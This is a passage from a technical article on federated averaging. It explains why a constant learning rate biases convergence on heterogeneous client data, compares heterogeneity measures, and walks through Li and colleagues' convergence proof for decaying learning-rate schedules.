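choosing the best a from 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. With the decay, federated averaging also got to the minimum when E was above 1.

The learning rate starts at 0.04 and falls to 0.02 at t = 500, 50,000 or 5 million, depending on a. Such slow decay makes sense here because information about the fixed ends has to travel along the whole chain. At η = 0.04 with one local step, the slowest part of the error takes about 13,500 steps to shrink by a factor of ten.

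The error is small here. If we neglect the tiny μ, then by the leading formula the fixed point is about 0.079(E − 1)η from the solution, which has length 2.6. At η = 0.04 and E = 10, the error is about 1% of that length. The run therefore illustrates that the error exists, but it doesn't suggest that a constant rate would seriously harm a model of this kind.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 4 covers any fixed learning rate, but the lower bound in its proof holds only for small ones. For larger rates, Li and colleagues assert without argument that w̃ and w* differ. In their construction with μ = 0, the following argument fills this gap for every η below 1/4. If a round starts at w*, client 1's first step raises the parameter it shares with client 2 and changes nothing else. All entries of I − ηA_1 are non-negative, so in later steps a rise in one parameter cannot lower any other.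 Parameter p, just before the shared one, rises in the second step and stays above its starting value. No other client has data about p, so the server's average for it also ends above its value at w*, and w* cannot be a fixed point.

The table lists the exact size of the error for the two-client case at η = 0.1, next to the lower bound from Theorem 5.

| E | Fixed point w̃ | Distance from w* | Lower bound |
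|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.833, 0.667, 0.5, 0.333, 0.167) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.836, 0.673, 0.5, 0.327, 0.164) | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10 | (0.859, 0.729, 0.5, 0.271, 0.141) | 0.095 | 0.013 |
| 50 | (0.947, 0.904, 0.5, 0.096, 0.053) | 0.372 | 0.072 |
| no limit | (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.527 | not valid |

For moderate E, the true distance is five to seven times the lower bound. But the bound grows in proportion to E − 1, while the distance can never exceed 0.527. At this learning rate, the two cross near E = 360, and the inequality is false for larger E. "Small enough" must therefore mean that η is small relative to E, so η cannot stay fixed as E grows.

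The theorem is consistent with an upper bound from the same year. Li and colleagues report that Khaled, Mishchenko and Richtárik showed that local gradient descent with a constant rate gets to within order η²E² of the optimum. This bound is on the excess loss, while the lower bound of order η(E − 1) is on the distance from the optimum. If both were on the distance, they would conflict for small η. But near a minimum the excess loss grows with the square of the distance, and in the two-client case the excess loss at the fixed point is about η²(E − 1)²/432, so the two results agree on the order of the error. The upper bound alone does not rule out that the model always gets to w* and that a better proof would show it, but the counterexample does.

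Theorem 4 constructs one extreme family of problems, in which most parameters matter to only one client and any two clients share at most one parameter, so it does not show that every non-IID problem fails. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) gives a convergence bound that measures heterogeneity by the average drift at the optimum, which is the size of the averaged update, suitably scaled, when a round starts at w*. In the two-client example with E = 2, this update is the small vector computed above, (η²/12) · (0, 1, 0, −1, 0). On other problems the clients' later steps may cancel almost as well as their first ones, however different the data are, and the paper finds drift close to zero on several datasets. Li and colleagues' result rules out a general guarantee for constant rates, but whether federated averaging converges to the wrong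 point on a particular problem depends on what remains of the clients' updates after averaging.

### Divergence without convexity

On Li and colleagues' problem, the damage is at least limited. The model converges, and the error can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small enough learning rate. Neither is guaranteed for non-convex losses, as Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *FedPD*, demonstrated with two clients and one parameter x:

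f_1(x) = x²/2 and f_2(x) = −x²/2.

The average of the two losses is zero everywhere, so every x is a solution. The gradient of the average is also zero, so gradient descent on it would stay where it started.

Client 1's gradient is x, so each of its steps multiplies x by 1 − η. Client 2's gradient is −x, so each of its steps multiplies x by 1 + η. After E steps the server averages the two results, and over the round x has been multiplied by

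½ [(1 + η)ᴱ + (1 − η)ᴱ].

In the expansion of the two powers, the odd powers of η cancel and the even ones remain:

1 + (E(E − 1)/2) η² + further terms that are never negative.

For E = 1 the factor is 1. For any E above 1 and any η > 0 it is greater than 1, so the model diverges from every starting point except zero. With η = 0.1 and E = 2 the factor is 1.01, and the model doubles in size about every 70 rounds. With η = 0.1 and E = 10 the factor is 1.47, and the model grows more than 2,000-fold in 20 rounds. A smaller constant learning rate slows the divergence but cannot prevent it.

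At x = 0, both clients' gradients are zero. In a convex problem, such a point would be a solution for every client, and local steps would do no harm there. Zhang and colleagues point out that the error in Khaled, Mishchenko and Richtárik's bound depends on how large the clients' gradients are at the solution, so the error would be zero in this case. Local steps can still do harm here because client 2's loss curves downward, so its steps amplify any deviation from zero by more than client 1's steps reduce it.

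This example is more artificial than the ridge regression because client 2's loss has no lower bound, so that client would diverge even if it trained alone. The usual losses for classification and regression cannot fall below zero. If client 2 had such a loss, the growth might stop once the model left the region where the loss curves downward. The example still shows that smoothness and a lower bound on the overall loss are not enough to guarantee convergence.

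Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the constant rate caused the divergence. In their variant, one step of each round keeps a rate of ½ while the rates of the other steps shrink like 1/√r, where r counts the local steps. The model still diverges. With E = 2, for instance, each round multiplies x by 1 + 1/(2√r), and the product of these factors grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a schedule of this type drives the average gradient to zero if the clients' gradients are bounded, but the gradients in this example are unbounded.

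A learning rate that decays fast enough prevents this divergence. Each round multiplies x by about 1 + E(E − 1)η²/2, so the total growth stays finite exactly when the squared learning rates have a finite sum over all rounds. A rate proportional to 1/t in round t meets this condition, and the model settles at a finite x, which is one of the solutions. With a rate proportional to 1/√t, the sum is infinite and the model still diverges.

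## Which differences between clients cause the error

Non-IID data do not by themselves make federated averaging converge to the wrong point. In the small-step formula for the bias, differences between clients enter only through the sum

Σ p_k (H_k − H) ∇F_k(w*),

which is a covariance, taken across clients, between curvature and gradient at the solution. The sum is zero if all clients have the same curvature there, and also if every client's gradient is zero there. It can be zero even when clients differ in both respects, provided the two differences are unrelated. For quadratic losses with one parameter we can check all of this exactly. The examples below use η = 0.1 and E = 10.

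### Small examples

Suppose two equally weighted clients have curvatures 1 and 4, and both losses have their minimum at w* = 1. Both gradients are zero there, so neither client moves and the model stays at the solution. From any other starting point, each round removes 82% of the remaining distance. Whatever the shape of the losses, a point that minimises every client's loss is a fixed point for any number of local steps. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, add that if convex losses share a minimiser, every minimiser of F minimises every client's loss.

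If both clients have curvature 2.5 and their minima are at 0 and 1, then w* = 0.5. In a round that starts at 0.5, the clients move almost to their own minima, ending at 0.028 and 0.972, and their average is still 0.5. Client drift therefore causes no error if it is symmetric, however large it is. In the fixed-point formula for quadratics, the factors C_k are all equal and cancel, so w̃ = w* for every E, provided all clients take the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

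Equal curvature across clients guarantees zero error only if the losses are also quadratic. Suppose the clients' losses differ only by a linear term, so their curvatures agree at every point, but this shared curvature varies from point to point. Clients that move in opposite directions from w* then encounter different curvatures, so their later gradients may not cancel. The leading term of the bias is still zero, but an error of order η² can remain.

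The two clients from the earlier sections have curvatures 1 and 4 and minima at 0 and 1, so they differ in both curvature and the direction they pull the model. The low-curvature client pulls it toward 0 and the high-curvature client pulls it toward 1. The two differences are therefore perfectly correlated, and the model settles at 0.604 instead of 0.8.

Adding the mirror image of each client around 0.8 removes the bias. The new clients have curvature 1 with a minimum at 1.6, and curvature 4 with a minimum at 0.6. The solution is still 0.8, and every client's gradient there is still 0.8 or −0.8. But the two clients with the same curvature now pull equally hard in opposite directions. Local steps weaken both pulls by the same factor, so they cancel for any E.

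In linear regression, the curvature of a client's squared error depends only on its inputs, while its gradient at w* also depends on the prediction errors at w*. Patel calls differences in the inputs covariate heterogeneity and differences in the relation between inputs and labels concept heterogeneity. Clients with different inputs still share a minimiser if all labels follow the same linear rule without noise. If the rules differ but the inputs have the same distribution, the clients have the same curvature, up to sampling error. Bias requires the inputs and the prediction errors to vary together from client to client.

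### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers measure how heterogeneous a set of clients is in several ways. The table lists four of these measures for the examples above, along with the bias.

| Clients | Γ | Gradient dissimilarity at w* | Curvature dissimilarity at w* | Average drift ρ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvatures 1 and 4, both minima at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature 2.5, minima at 0 and 1 | 0.313 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
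| Curvatures 1 and 4, minima at 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.161 | −0.196 |
| The same pair plus mirror images | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues measure the differences between clients with Γ = F* − Σ p_k F_k*, where F* is the smallest value of F and F_k* is the smallest value of F_k. Γ is the extra loss from giving all clients one model instead of giving each its own best one. If Γ is zero, w* minimises every client's loss and there is no bias. If Γ is positive, there may or may not be bias, since Γ is 0.2 both for the pair with bias and for the four clients without it.

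*Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that no single model can fit all clients' data perfectly if their local optima differ. This is also true of a model trained on the pooled data. The paper also concludes that the global model oscillates within a region instead of converging. Distinct optima do not always cause this, since the two clients with curvature 2.5 have different minima and their shared model still converges to w*.

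*Bounded gradient dissimilarity* is the most common assumption in convergence proofs for non-IID data. It requires a constant ζ such that

Σ p_k ‖∇F_k(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ ζ² for every w.

For quadratic losses, this assumption excludes the problem it is supposed to describe. The difference between two clients' gradients is (A_k − A_j)w plus a constant, which grows without limit as w grows unless A_k = A_j. As Patel notes, ζ can therefore be finite only if all clients have the same curvature and differ only in the linear terms of their losses. These are exactly the clients that have no heterogeneity bias. Patel and colleagues point out that, with exact gradients, the clients could even remove such differences themselves by exchanging gradients once before training.

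Many analyses therefore limit the clients' gradients only at the solution, by bounding Σ p_k ‖∇F_k(w*)‖². The table gives the square root of this sum. If the sum is zero, the clients share a solution and there is no bias. Otherwise, it doesn't determine the bias, because it depends only on the gradients. It is largest for the two clients with curvature 2.5, whose bias is zero.

Curvature dissimilarity is the corresponding root-mean-square difference between the clients' Hessians and H. For quadratic losses and ημE ≤ 1, Mangold and colleagues proved that the bias is at most η(E − 1)/μ times the product of the two dissimilarities. This bound is correctly zero when either dissimilarity is zero. But in the table it is 1.08 both for the pair with a bias of 0.196 and for the four clients with no bias, because it depends only on the sizes of the two kinds of difference and not on how they are correlated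 across clients.

Patel uses a stricter measure of curvature differences, τ, which is the largest difference between any two clients' Hessians at any point. The thesis relies mainly on τ to explain when local steps help. *Revisiting Consensus Error* (Patel, Zindari et al., 2025) develops this analysis further and tests it on distributed linear regression. If τ is small, the clients' later gradients change in similar ways, and local steps can beat methods that evaluate all gradients at the shared model. But τ is a worst case over all clients, points and directions, so it can be large even when there is no bias, as it is for the clients that share a minimum.

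The *average drift at the optimum*, ρ, avoids this by directly measuring whether the clients' updates cancel. It is the length of the averaged update in a round that starts at w*, divided by ηE. For the biased pair, ηE = 1 and the first round from w* = 0.8 ends at 0.639, so ρ is 0.161. The optimum w* is a fixed point exactly when ρ is zero. No other measure in the table has this property, but ρ depends on η and E as well as on the data, and computing it requires a good estimate of w*.

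### Why federated averaging often does better than predicted

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* introduced ρ to explain a mismatch between theory and practice. Heterogeneity harms federated averaging much as theory predicts on synthetic or artificially divided data, but the method converges well on many datasets naturally divided by user. In theory, Scaffold, which corrects the clients' steps for drift, should need far fewer rounds, yet it performs only about as well as federated averaging on many realistic datasets.

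The paper traces the mismatch to two steps in the usual proofs, which treat a round as a gradient step on F plus an error. Each client's contribution to the error is the difference between its average gradient during the round and its gradient at the start. Only the average of these contributions affects the shared model, but the first step replaces the squared length of that average with the average of the clients' squared lengths, which ignores any cancellation. For the two clients with curvature 2.5, the contributions each have size 0.78 but average to zero. The second step bounds each contribution by a quantity that grows in proportion to E, although a client's movement levels off as it approaches its own minimum.

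Cancellation can also arise in linear regression without any designed symmetry. Suppose every client's labels follow the same rule, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the inputs x. The clients' inputs may have very different distributions, so their curvatures differ. Because each client has only a few examples, the label noise also shifts its minimum away from w*, and enough noise can make the gradient dissimilarity arbitrarily large. But the noise is as likely to push a high-curvature client's minimum in one direction as in the other, which makes this a random version of the example with four mirror-image clients.

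With M clients holding n examples each, ρ is of order 1/√(nM), while the gradient dissimilarity is of order 1/√n. Having a hundred times as many clients therefore reduces the drift about tenfold and leaves the dissimilarity unchanged. The drift shrinks because the new clients have independent label noise. A thousand copies of each client left the fixed point where it was in the earlier result because copies repeat the same correlation. As the number of clients goes to infinity, federated averaging with a constant, suitably small learning rate converges to w*, and more local steps speed up convergence without changing the limit.

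The paper tested the idea on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and on predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts. It first trained a model by ordinary mini-batch gradient descent to approximate w*, then let clients take local steps from that model. On both datasets, ρ² stayed close to zero as E increased, while the average of the clients' squared contributions slowly rose. The paper also measured the error at several points during a federated training run on FEMNIST. At rounds 50 and 100, the bound that ignores cancellation was about ten times the quantity it bounds. Both rose slowly with E and then levelled off, rather than growing quadratically as the standard proofs allow.

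These measurements are good evidence that the usual bounds are too pessimistic, but weaker evidence that the bias is small, because a small drift can still cause a large error. For quadratic losses and small steps, the bias is roughly the average drift multiplied by H⁻¹, so in a flat direction with curvature 0.001, a drift of 0.001 per unit of ηE moves the fixed point by about 1. The paper's theorem includes a similar dependence on curvature, through the term 20ρ²/μ² in its bound on the squared distance from w*. Errors in flat directions affect the loss less than the parameters, but whether a drift "close to zero" is negligible still depends on the curvature. The theorem also assumes strongly convex losses, and the FEMNIST network's loss is non-convex.

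The regression example also depends on the model being able to represent the common rule. Suppose we fit the line y = wx to two clients whose labels follow y = x² without noise. One client has only the input 1, and the other has only the input 2. Their losses are ½(w − 1)² and 2(w − 2)², so their curvatures are 1 and 4 and their minima are at 1 and 2. This is the biased pair again, shifted by 1, so the solution is 1.8 and the fixed point is 1.604. Both clients follow the same rule, but the best-fitting slope depends on the input, so their minima differ along with their curvatures.

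The version published in 2024 restates the assumption as the "client consensus hypothesis", that on certain datasets the average client update starting from the optimum is close to zero. The limit to certain datasets is appropriate, because federated data in general doesn't guarantee this. If the drift is very large, the 2022 version suggests training personalised models instead of seeking a better way to optimise a single model.

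A small ρ also does not guarantee fast convergence. Patel and colleagues proved that, for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, a bound on ρ is not enough to give local steps an advantage over mini-batch gradient descent. An earlier workshop paper, *On the Still Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2023), suggested that several heterogeneity assumptions may be useful only if each client's loss is strongly convex. Liu, Liao and colleagues agree in *On the Power of Adaptive Weighted Aggregation in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that common heterogeneity measures are part of the mismatch, but their proof that federated averaging can handle heterogeneity requires suitable client weights.

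### Two effects of gradient noise

Gradient noise can keep the shared model away from w* whether or not the clients differ. Its more familiar effect is random scatter. Suppose each gradient in the biased pair has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With η = 0.1 and E = 10, the shared model fluctuates around 0.604 with a standard deviation of 0.126. With a thousand copies of each client, the standard deviation falls to 0.004.

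The other effect is the shift of the mean for non-quadratic losses, which comes from uneven curvature. Suppose the curvature is greater to the right of the minimum than to the left. If the model scattered evenly around w*, the steeper gradients on the right would push it back harder than those on the left, so its mean settles somewhat to the left, on the flatter side. For a one-parameter loss F shared by all N clients, small steps give approximately

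scatter variance V ≈ ησ²/(2F″N) and shift ≈ −F‴V/(2F″),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and the derivatives are taken at w*. Mangold and colleagues proved the general form with many parameters, and showed that with non-IID data the noise-induced shift and the heterogeneity bias simply add up to leading order. A smaller noise term of order η²E remains even with very many clients, because each local model also scatters within a round, before the server averages.

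Given these formulas, varying the batch size and E should help tell the errors apart. Larger batches reduce the scatter and the noise-induced shift but not the heterogeneity bias. Setting E = 1 removes that bias but not the effects of noise.

Mangold and colleagues separated the bias caused by noise from the bias caused by heterogeneity in an experiment with penalised logistic regression on ten clients. One synthetic dataset was IID but very noisy. The other had little noise, but half the clients had shuffled labels. Scaffold dealt with the bias on the heterogeneous data but did not remove the bias on the noisy IID data. A correction that combines runs at two learning rates reduced the noise bias and removed only part of the heterogeneity bias.

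### Models that fit every client's data

A large enough model may be able to fit every example on every client. If some w gives each example its smallest possible loss, w also minimises every client's loss, and Γ is zero. Each example's gradient is also zero at w, so small batches add no noise. Federated averaging with a constant learning rate then leaves w unchanged, however different the clients' data are. Adding a penalty on large parameters generally prevents this, because the clients' penalised losses no longer share a minimiser.

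Even when clients share a minimiser, they may need many rounds to find it. Patel and colleagues give an example with two parameters and two clients, in which each client's data determine only one of the parameters. In every round, one client corrects the first parameter and the other leaves it unchanged, so averaging halves the correction. Each round multiplies the error by (1 + (1 − ηL)ᴱ)/2. For η below 1/L, this factor never falls below one half, no matter how many local steps the clients take.

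*Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a two-layer convolutional network. Each synthetic image has one patch containing a signal that determines the label and another containing random noise, and the signal may differ between clients. If the number of input dimensions is at least on the order of the square of the number of examples and the learning rate is small enough, then with high probability federated averaging brings the training loss below any chosen positive level. Unlike earlier proofs for large networks, this one does not require the weights to stay close to their starting values.

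The guarantee concerns the training loss, which a network of this size can reduce by memorising noise. Huang and colleagues found that if the clients' signals are all different, the averaged network can do worse on new data than networks that the clients train alone. Fitting every client's data therefore removes the optimisation error, but a single shared model may still be a poor choice.

### Separable logistic regression

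Logistic regression can avoid the bias even when its loss has no minimiser. Suppose some direction u separates the combined data, meaning that y⟨u, x⟩ > 0 for every example x with label y = ±1. As w grows in the direction of u, the loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) falls toward zero on every example but never reaches it. The loss therefore has no finite minimiser w*, so the bias formula does not apply.

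There also cannot be a wrong fixed point. A gradient step on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of yx for each of the client's examples, so it always increases ⟨w, u⟩. Local steps change how much each example contributes to the average, but its contribution along u stays positive. Although the clients' updates may conflict in other directions, they all have a positive component along u, so their average cannot be zero.

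The absence of a fixed point does not prove that the loss goes to zero. Crawshaw, Woodworth and Liu (2025), in *Constant Stepsize Local GD for Logistic Regression*, proved that it does, with exact gradients, for any constant η > 0 and any number of local steps. The loss may go up and down during an initial unstable phase. After τ rounds, where τ here stands for the length of that phase, the loss in round r satisfies

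F(w_r) ≤ 16 / (ηEγ²(r − τ)),

where γ is the margin, the smallest value of y⟨u, x⟩ over all examples for the best direction u of length one. Earlier analyses of local gradient descent required η to be at most of order 1/E. The same group's previous paper, *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025), used a two-stage schedule that starts with such a small rate and then raises it, the opposite of a decay.

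Crawshaw and colleagues tested constant learning rates on a synthetic problem with two clients and on 1,000 MNIST images divided among five clients with different data. They ran 2,048 rounds with up to 64 local steps per round. Increasing either η or E while holding the other fixed lowered the final loss, despite spikes early in training, but all runs with η = 1,024 diverged. This divergence is compatible with the theorem because its guarantee may start very late. With two clients, one local step and this learning rate, the formula for τ gives more than 570,000 rounds. At lower rates the runs became stable far sooner than the theorem guarantees, so the bound on the unstable phase is probably loose.

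The theorem also does not show that local steps are worth taking. Apart from minor terms, η and E appear in the guarantee only as a product, so one step at rate ηE has about the same guarantee as E steps at rate η. In the experiments, the final loss was also nearly identical whenever ηE was the same, although runs with more local steps tended to become stable earlier.

All of this depends on the data being separable. If the labels are noisy enough that no direction separates the combined data, or if the loss penalizes large parameters, logistic regression has a finite solution. The individual clients' gradients are generally nonzero at that solution, so federated averaging with a constant learning rate can again converge to the wrong point.

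## How a decaying learning rate restores convergence

Each client learning rate has its own fixed point, which gets closer to w* as the rate gets smaller. If the rate decays to zero during training, the fixed point moves to w* and the model follows it.

The table below shows this for the two clients with curvatures 1 and 4 and minima at 0 and 1. The solution is w* = 0.8. The run starts at w = 0, with ten local steps per round and a learning rate of 0.1/r in round r.

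| Round r | Rate η | Fixed point for this rate | Model after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.622 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.756 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.763 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.798 | 0.796 |

With a constant rate of 0.1, the model would have stopped at 0.604 by the fifth round. With the decaying rate, it keeps moving toward the solution at 0.8, a little behind the fixed point. When the round number r is large, the fixed point is about 0.216/r below the solution, and the model is about 0.36/r below the solution.

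The model can keep up with the fixed point because the fixed point moves more slowly as the learning rate decays. For quadratic losses, Charles and Konečný bound the distance between the fixed points of two learning rates by a constant times the difference between the rates. (Their printed constant does not depend on E, but it should. In the two-client example with 1,000 local steps, a rate of 0.00001 shifts the fixed point by 0.0024, almost four times their bound.) With a rate proportional to 1/r, the fixed point moves by an amount of order 1/r² in each round, while the model closes a fraction of order 1/r of its distance to the fixed point. These two movements balance when that distance is of order 1/r.

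The rate has to fall to zero, since a rate that levels off at some η > 0 leaves the model at the fixed point for that η. But it must not fall too fast. If we halve the rate after every round, again starting from 0.1, the model stops at about 0.725, and from a different starting point it would stop somewhere else. In this example, a round with a small rate multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2.5ηE. If the rates have a finite sum, the product of these factors stays above zero, so part of the initial error is never removed. The rates must therefore go to zero while their sum grows without limit, as it does for 1/r.

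### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues proved that a suitable schedule works for a much larger class of losses than quadratics, and with noisy gradients. Let t count the local steps that each client has taken since training began, so T steps make T/E rounds. Their Theorem 1 covers full participation and makes four assumptions:

- Every client's loss is smooth with constant L.
- Every client's loss is strongly convex with constant μ.
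- The gradient noise of client k has variance at most σ_k².
- The expected squared length of every stochastic gradient that a client computes is at most G².

With κ = L/μ and γ = max{8κ, E}, the schedule is

η_t = 2/(μ(γ + t)),

and after T steps the expected excess loss satisfies

E[F(w_T)] − F* ≤ κ/(γ + T − 1) · (2B/μ + (μγ/2) E‖w_1 − w*‖²),

where the E in front of a bracket or a squared length stands for an expected value and

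B = Σ p_k²σ_k² + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G².

The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the model converges to the solution however different the clients are. The constant B combines three sources of error in each step: gradient noise, client differences (measured by Γ), and client drift. Only the drift term depends on E, the number of local steps, and it is zero when E = 1.

In the two-client example with E = 10, L = 4, μ = 1 and γ = 32. The learning rate starts at about 0.06 and halves after 33 steps, or a little over three rounds.

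### The proof

The proof follows the average of the clients' models, w̄_t = Σ p_k w_k, at every local step. Between communications nobody computes this average, but it is well defined. When the server does average the models, w̄_t does not change, because every client's model simply becomes equal to it. Apart from noise, each step therefore has the form

w̄_{t+1} = w̄_t − η_t Σ p_k ∇F_k(w_k).

This differs from ordinary gradient descent on F only in that the clients evaluate their gradients at their own models instead of at w̄_t. The proof therefore has to bound how far those models spread.

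Let Δ_t be the expected squared distance between w̄_t and w*. If η_t is at most 1/(4L), then

Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_tμ)Δ_t + η_t² Σ p_k²σ_k² + 6Lη_t²Γ + 2 E Σ p_k‖w̄_t − w_k‖².

Li and colleagues derive this one-step inequality by expanding the squared distance to w* after the step. Strong convexity gives the factor 1 − η_tμ, which shrinks that distance. The noise is independent across clients, so the variances add, each multiplied by the square of its client's weight. For N equally weighted clients with the same noise variance σ², the noise term is η_t²σ²/N.

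The Γ term comes from the squared length of the averaged gradient. By smoothness, the squared length of client k's gradient at w is at most 2L(F_k(w) − F_k*). At the solution, this bound averages to 2LΓ over the clients, which is positive if no single model minimizes every client's loss. The last term is the spread of the clients' models around their average.

To bound the spread, consider the most recent step t₀ at which all clients had the same model. Since then each client has taken at most E − 1 steps, and each step has an expected squared length of at most η²G² at the rate then in force. The expected squared distance from the shared model is therefore at most η_{t₀}²(E − 1)²G². The models' spread around their own average is no larger than this. If the rate at the start of the round was at most twice the current one, we get

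E Σ p_k‖w̄_t − w_k‖² ≤ 4η_t²(E − 1)²G².

This is the step that makes decay work. Drift enters the one-step inequality without a factor of η, but its size is proportional to η², because a smaller rate shortens the clients' excursions. All three disturbances now have the factor η_t², and together they give the recursion

Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_tμ)Δ_t + η_t²B.

It remains to show by induction that Δ_t ≤ v/(γ + t) for some constant v. Write the schedule as η_t = β/(γ + t) with βμ > 1, and set

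v = max{β²B/(βμ − 1), (γ + 1)Δ_1}.

The second entry makes the claim true at t = 1. Suppose it holds at step t, and write s = γ + t. Then

Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − βμ/s)(v/s) + β²B/s² = (s − 1)v/s² + [β²B − (βμ − 1)v]/s².

The first entry in the definition of v ensures that the square bracket is not positive. Since (s − 1)(s + 1) is less than s², the remaining term is at most v/(s + 1), which is the claim for step t + 1.

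With β = 2/μ, the constant v is at most 4B/μ² + (γ + 1)Δ_1. By smoothness, the excess loss is at most L/2 times the squared distance, which gives the theorem. (The appendix uses an offset γ that is smaller by one, which accounts for the −1 in the theorem's denominator.)

### Why a constant rate leaves a floor

We can rewrite the recursion as a weighted average:

Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_tμ) · Δ_t + η_tμ · (η_tB/μ).

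Each step moves the bound on the squared distance a fraction η_tμ of the way toward η_tB/μ. If η is constant, the bound converges to ηB/μ. If η_t decays to zero, then η_tB/μ does too, and the bound also converges to zero as long as the fractions η_tμ have an infinite sum. These are the same two conditions on the learning rate as in the example.

A rate proportional to 1/√t also drives Δ_t to zero, though more slowly than 1/t, so the squared rates do not need a finite sum here. In the non-convex example of Zhang and colleagues, the model diverged under the same schedule because no contraction offset the growth from local steps.

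The floor in the recursion is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that a constant rate fails. With E = 1 and exact gradients, federated averaging is ordinary gradient descent. At η = 0.05, the two-client example then has B = 6LΓ = 4.8 and a floor of 0.24, yet the model converges to w* exactly. When heterogeneity does bias the result, the floor has the wrong order in η, because it allows a squared distance proportional to η while the squared bias is proportional to η². Li and colleagues instead rely on their counterexample for the claim that decay is necessary.

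The theorem's constants are also very loose. In the two-client example with E = 10, starting at w = 0, client 2's first gradient has length 4, so G² is at least 16 and the theorem bounds the excess loss after 100 rounds by about 80. The actual excess loss starts at only 0.8 and, under the theorem's schedule, is below 0.0001 after 100 rounds. The theorem shows that the model converges and that the error falls at least as fast as 1/T, but its constants are of little use for planning a run.

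### The assumption of bounded gradients

The fourth assumption has drawn the most criticism. Khaled, Mishchenko and Richtárik (2019), in *Tighter Theory for Local SGD on Identical and Heterogeneous Data*, call it "pathological". The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit as w moves away from the minimum, so no G can bound them everywhere. They also object that G is a poor measure of how much the clients differ. Even if all clients have identical data, G is still positive, and a bound that contains it does not improve.

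The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because Li and colleagues need the bound only at the models that clients actually visit. At those models, the bound follows from the other three assumptions, though neither paper gives this argument. With a rate of at most 1/L, one local step multiplies the root-mean-square distance from w* by at most 1 − ημ and then adds at most η(‖∇F_k(w*)‖ + σ_k). The distance therefore never exceeds its initial value or the largest value of (‖∇F_k(w*)‖ + σ_k)/μ across clients, whichever is larger. Averaging cannot move the shared model beyond that limit, and smoothness bounds the gradients within it. But the resulting G can be about κ times as large as the clients' gradients at the solution, which would put a factor of κ² into B.

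The objection that G measures the wrong thing stands. Khaled and colleagues propose the size of the clients' stochastic gradients at the solution instead, and later proofs took this route. *Local SGD* (2020) gives a bound for strongly convex losses in which the term for local steps is

2e(E − 1)(3(E − 1)ζ*² + σ²),

where e is Euler's number, ζ*² is the average squared length of the clients' gradients at w*, and σ² bounds the noise. This term also vanishes when E = 1. With exact gradients it vanishes too when the clients share a minimiser, as it should.

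### When only some clients take part

If the server averages m of the N clients in each round, the recursion gains one more disturbance, and B becomes B + C. Li and colleagues analyse two ways of drawing the clients. In Theorem 2, the server draws m times with replacement, picking client k with probability p_k, and takes the plain average of the results. This gives

C = 4E²G²/m.

In Theorem 3, all weights are equal and the server draws m different clients uniformly at random, which gives

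C = ((N − m)/(N − 1)) · 4E²G²/m.

In both cases the sampled average equals the full average in expectation, so sampling adds variance but no systematic error. The variance is proportional to η² because it depends on how far the clients have moved apart in the round. The same induction therefore still applies. In Theorem 3, C is zero if every client takes part, since there is then no sampling variance.

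C has a factor of E² where the drift term has (E − 1)², so C does not vanish when clients take a single step (E = 1). When the server samples clients, a constant learning rate generally leaves random scatter even with E = 1 and exact gradients, because the clients' gradients cancel at w* only when the server adds up all of them.

For large E, C is at most about half the drift term in B, even if m = 1. Li and colleagues conclude that a low participation rate need not slow training much, and in their experiments on one synthetic dataset, the number of participants had little effect. The bound alone is weak support for this conclusion, because its drift term is such an overestimate that it could mask a large effect of m.

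Theorem 3 requires equal weights, which real clients rarely have. Multiplying each client's loss by Np_k turns F into a plain average, so the theorem applies, but it also widens the range of curvatures, and the condition number in the theorem grows by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. On an unbalanced version of MNIST, the rescaled method was stable but slower, while uniform sampling without rescaling was somewhat unstable.

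### Decay per step and decay per round

In the theorem, the learning rate falls at every local step. In their logistic regression experiments, Li and colleagues instead kept it constant within each round, using η_0/(1 + r) in round r, with r starting at zero. They chose η_0 from 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A per-round schedule is simpler because the server can send the rate with the model.

The condition that connects the two is

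η_t ≤ 2η_{t+E},

meaning that the rate may not fall by more than half over E steps, the length of one round. The drift bound needs this because clients may have drifted early in the round at a higher rate than the current one. For the schedule 2/(μ(γ + t)), it holds if γ is at least about E, which is why E appears in the definition of γ. For η_0/(1 + r), the largest drop is from η_0 to η_0/2 after the first round, so this schedule just meets the condition.

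The condition controls drift but does not guarantee that the learning rates have an infinite sum. Halving the rate after every round also meets the condition, but the rates then have a finite sum, and training stops short of the solution.

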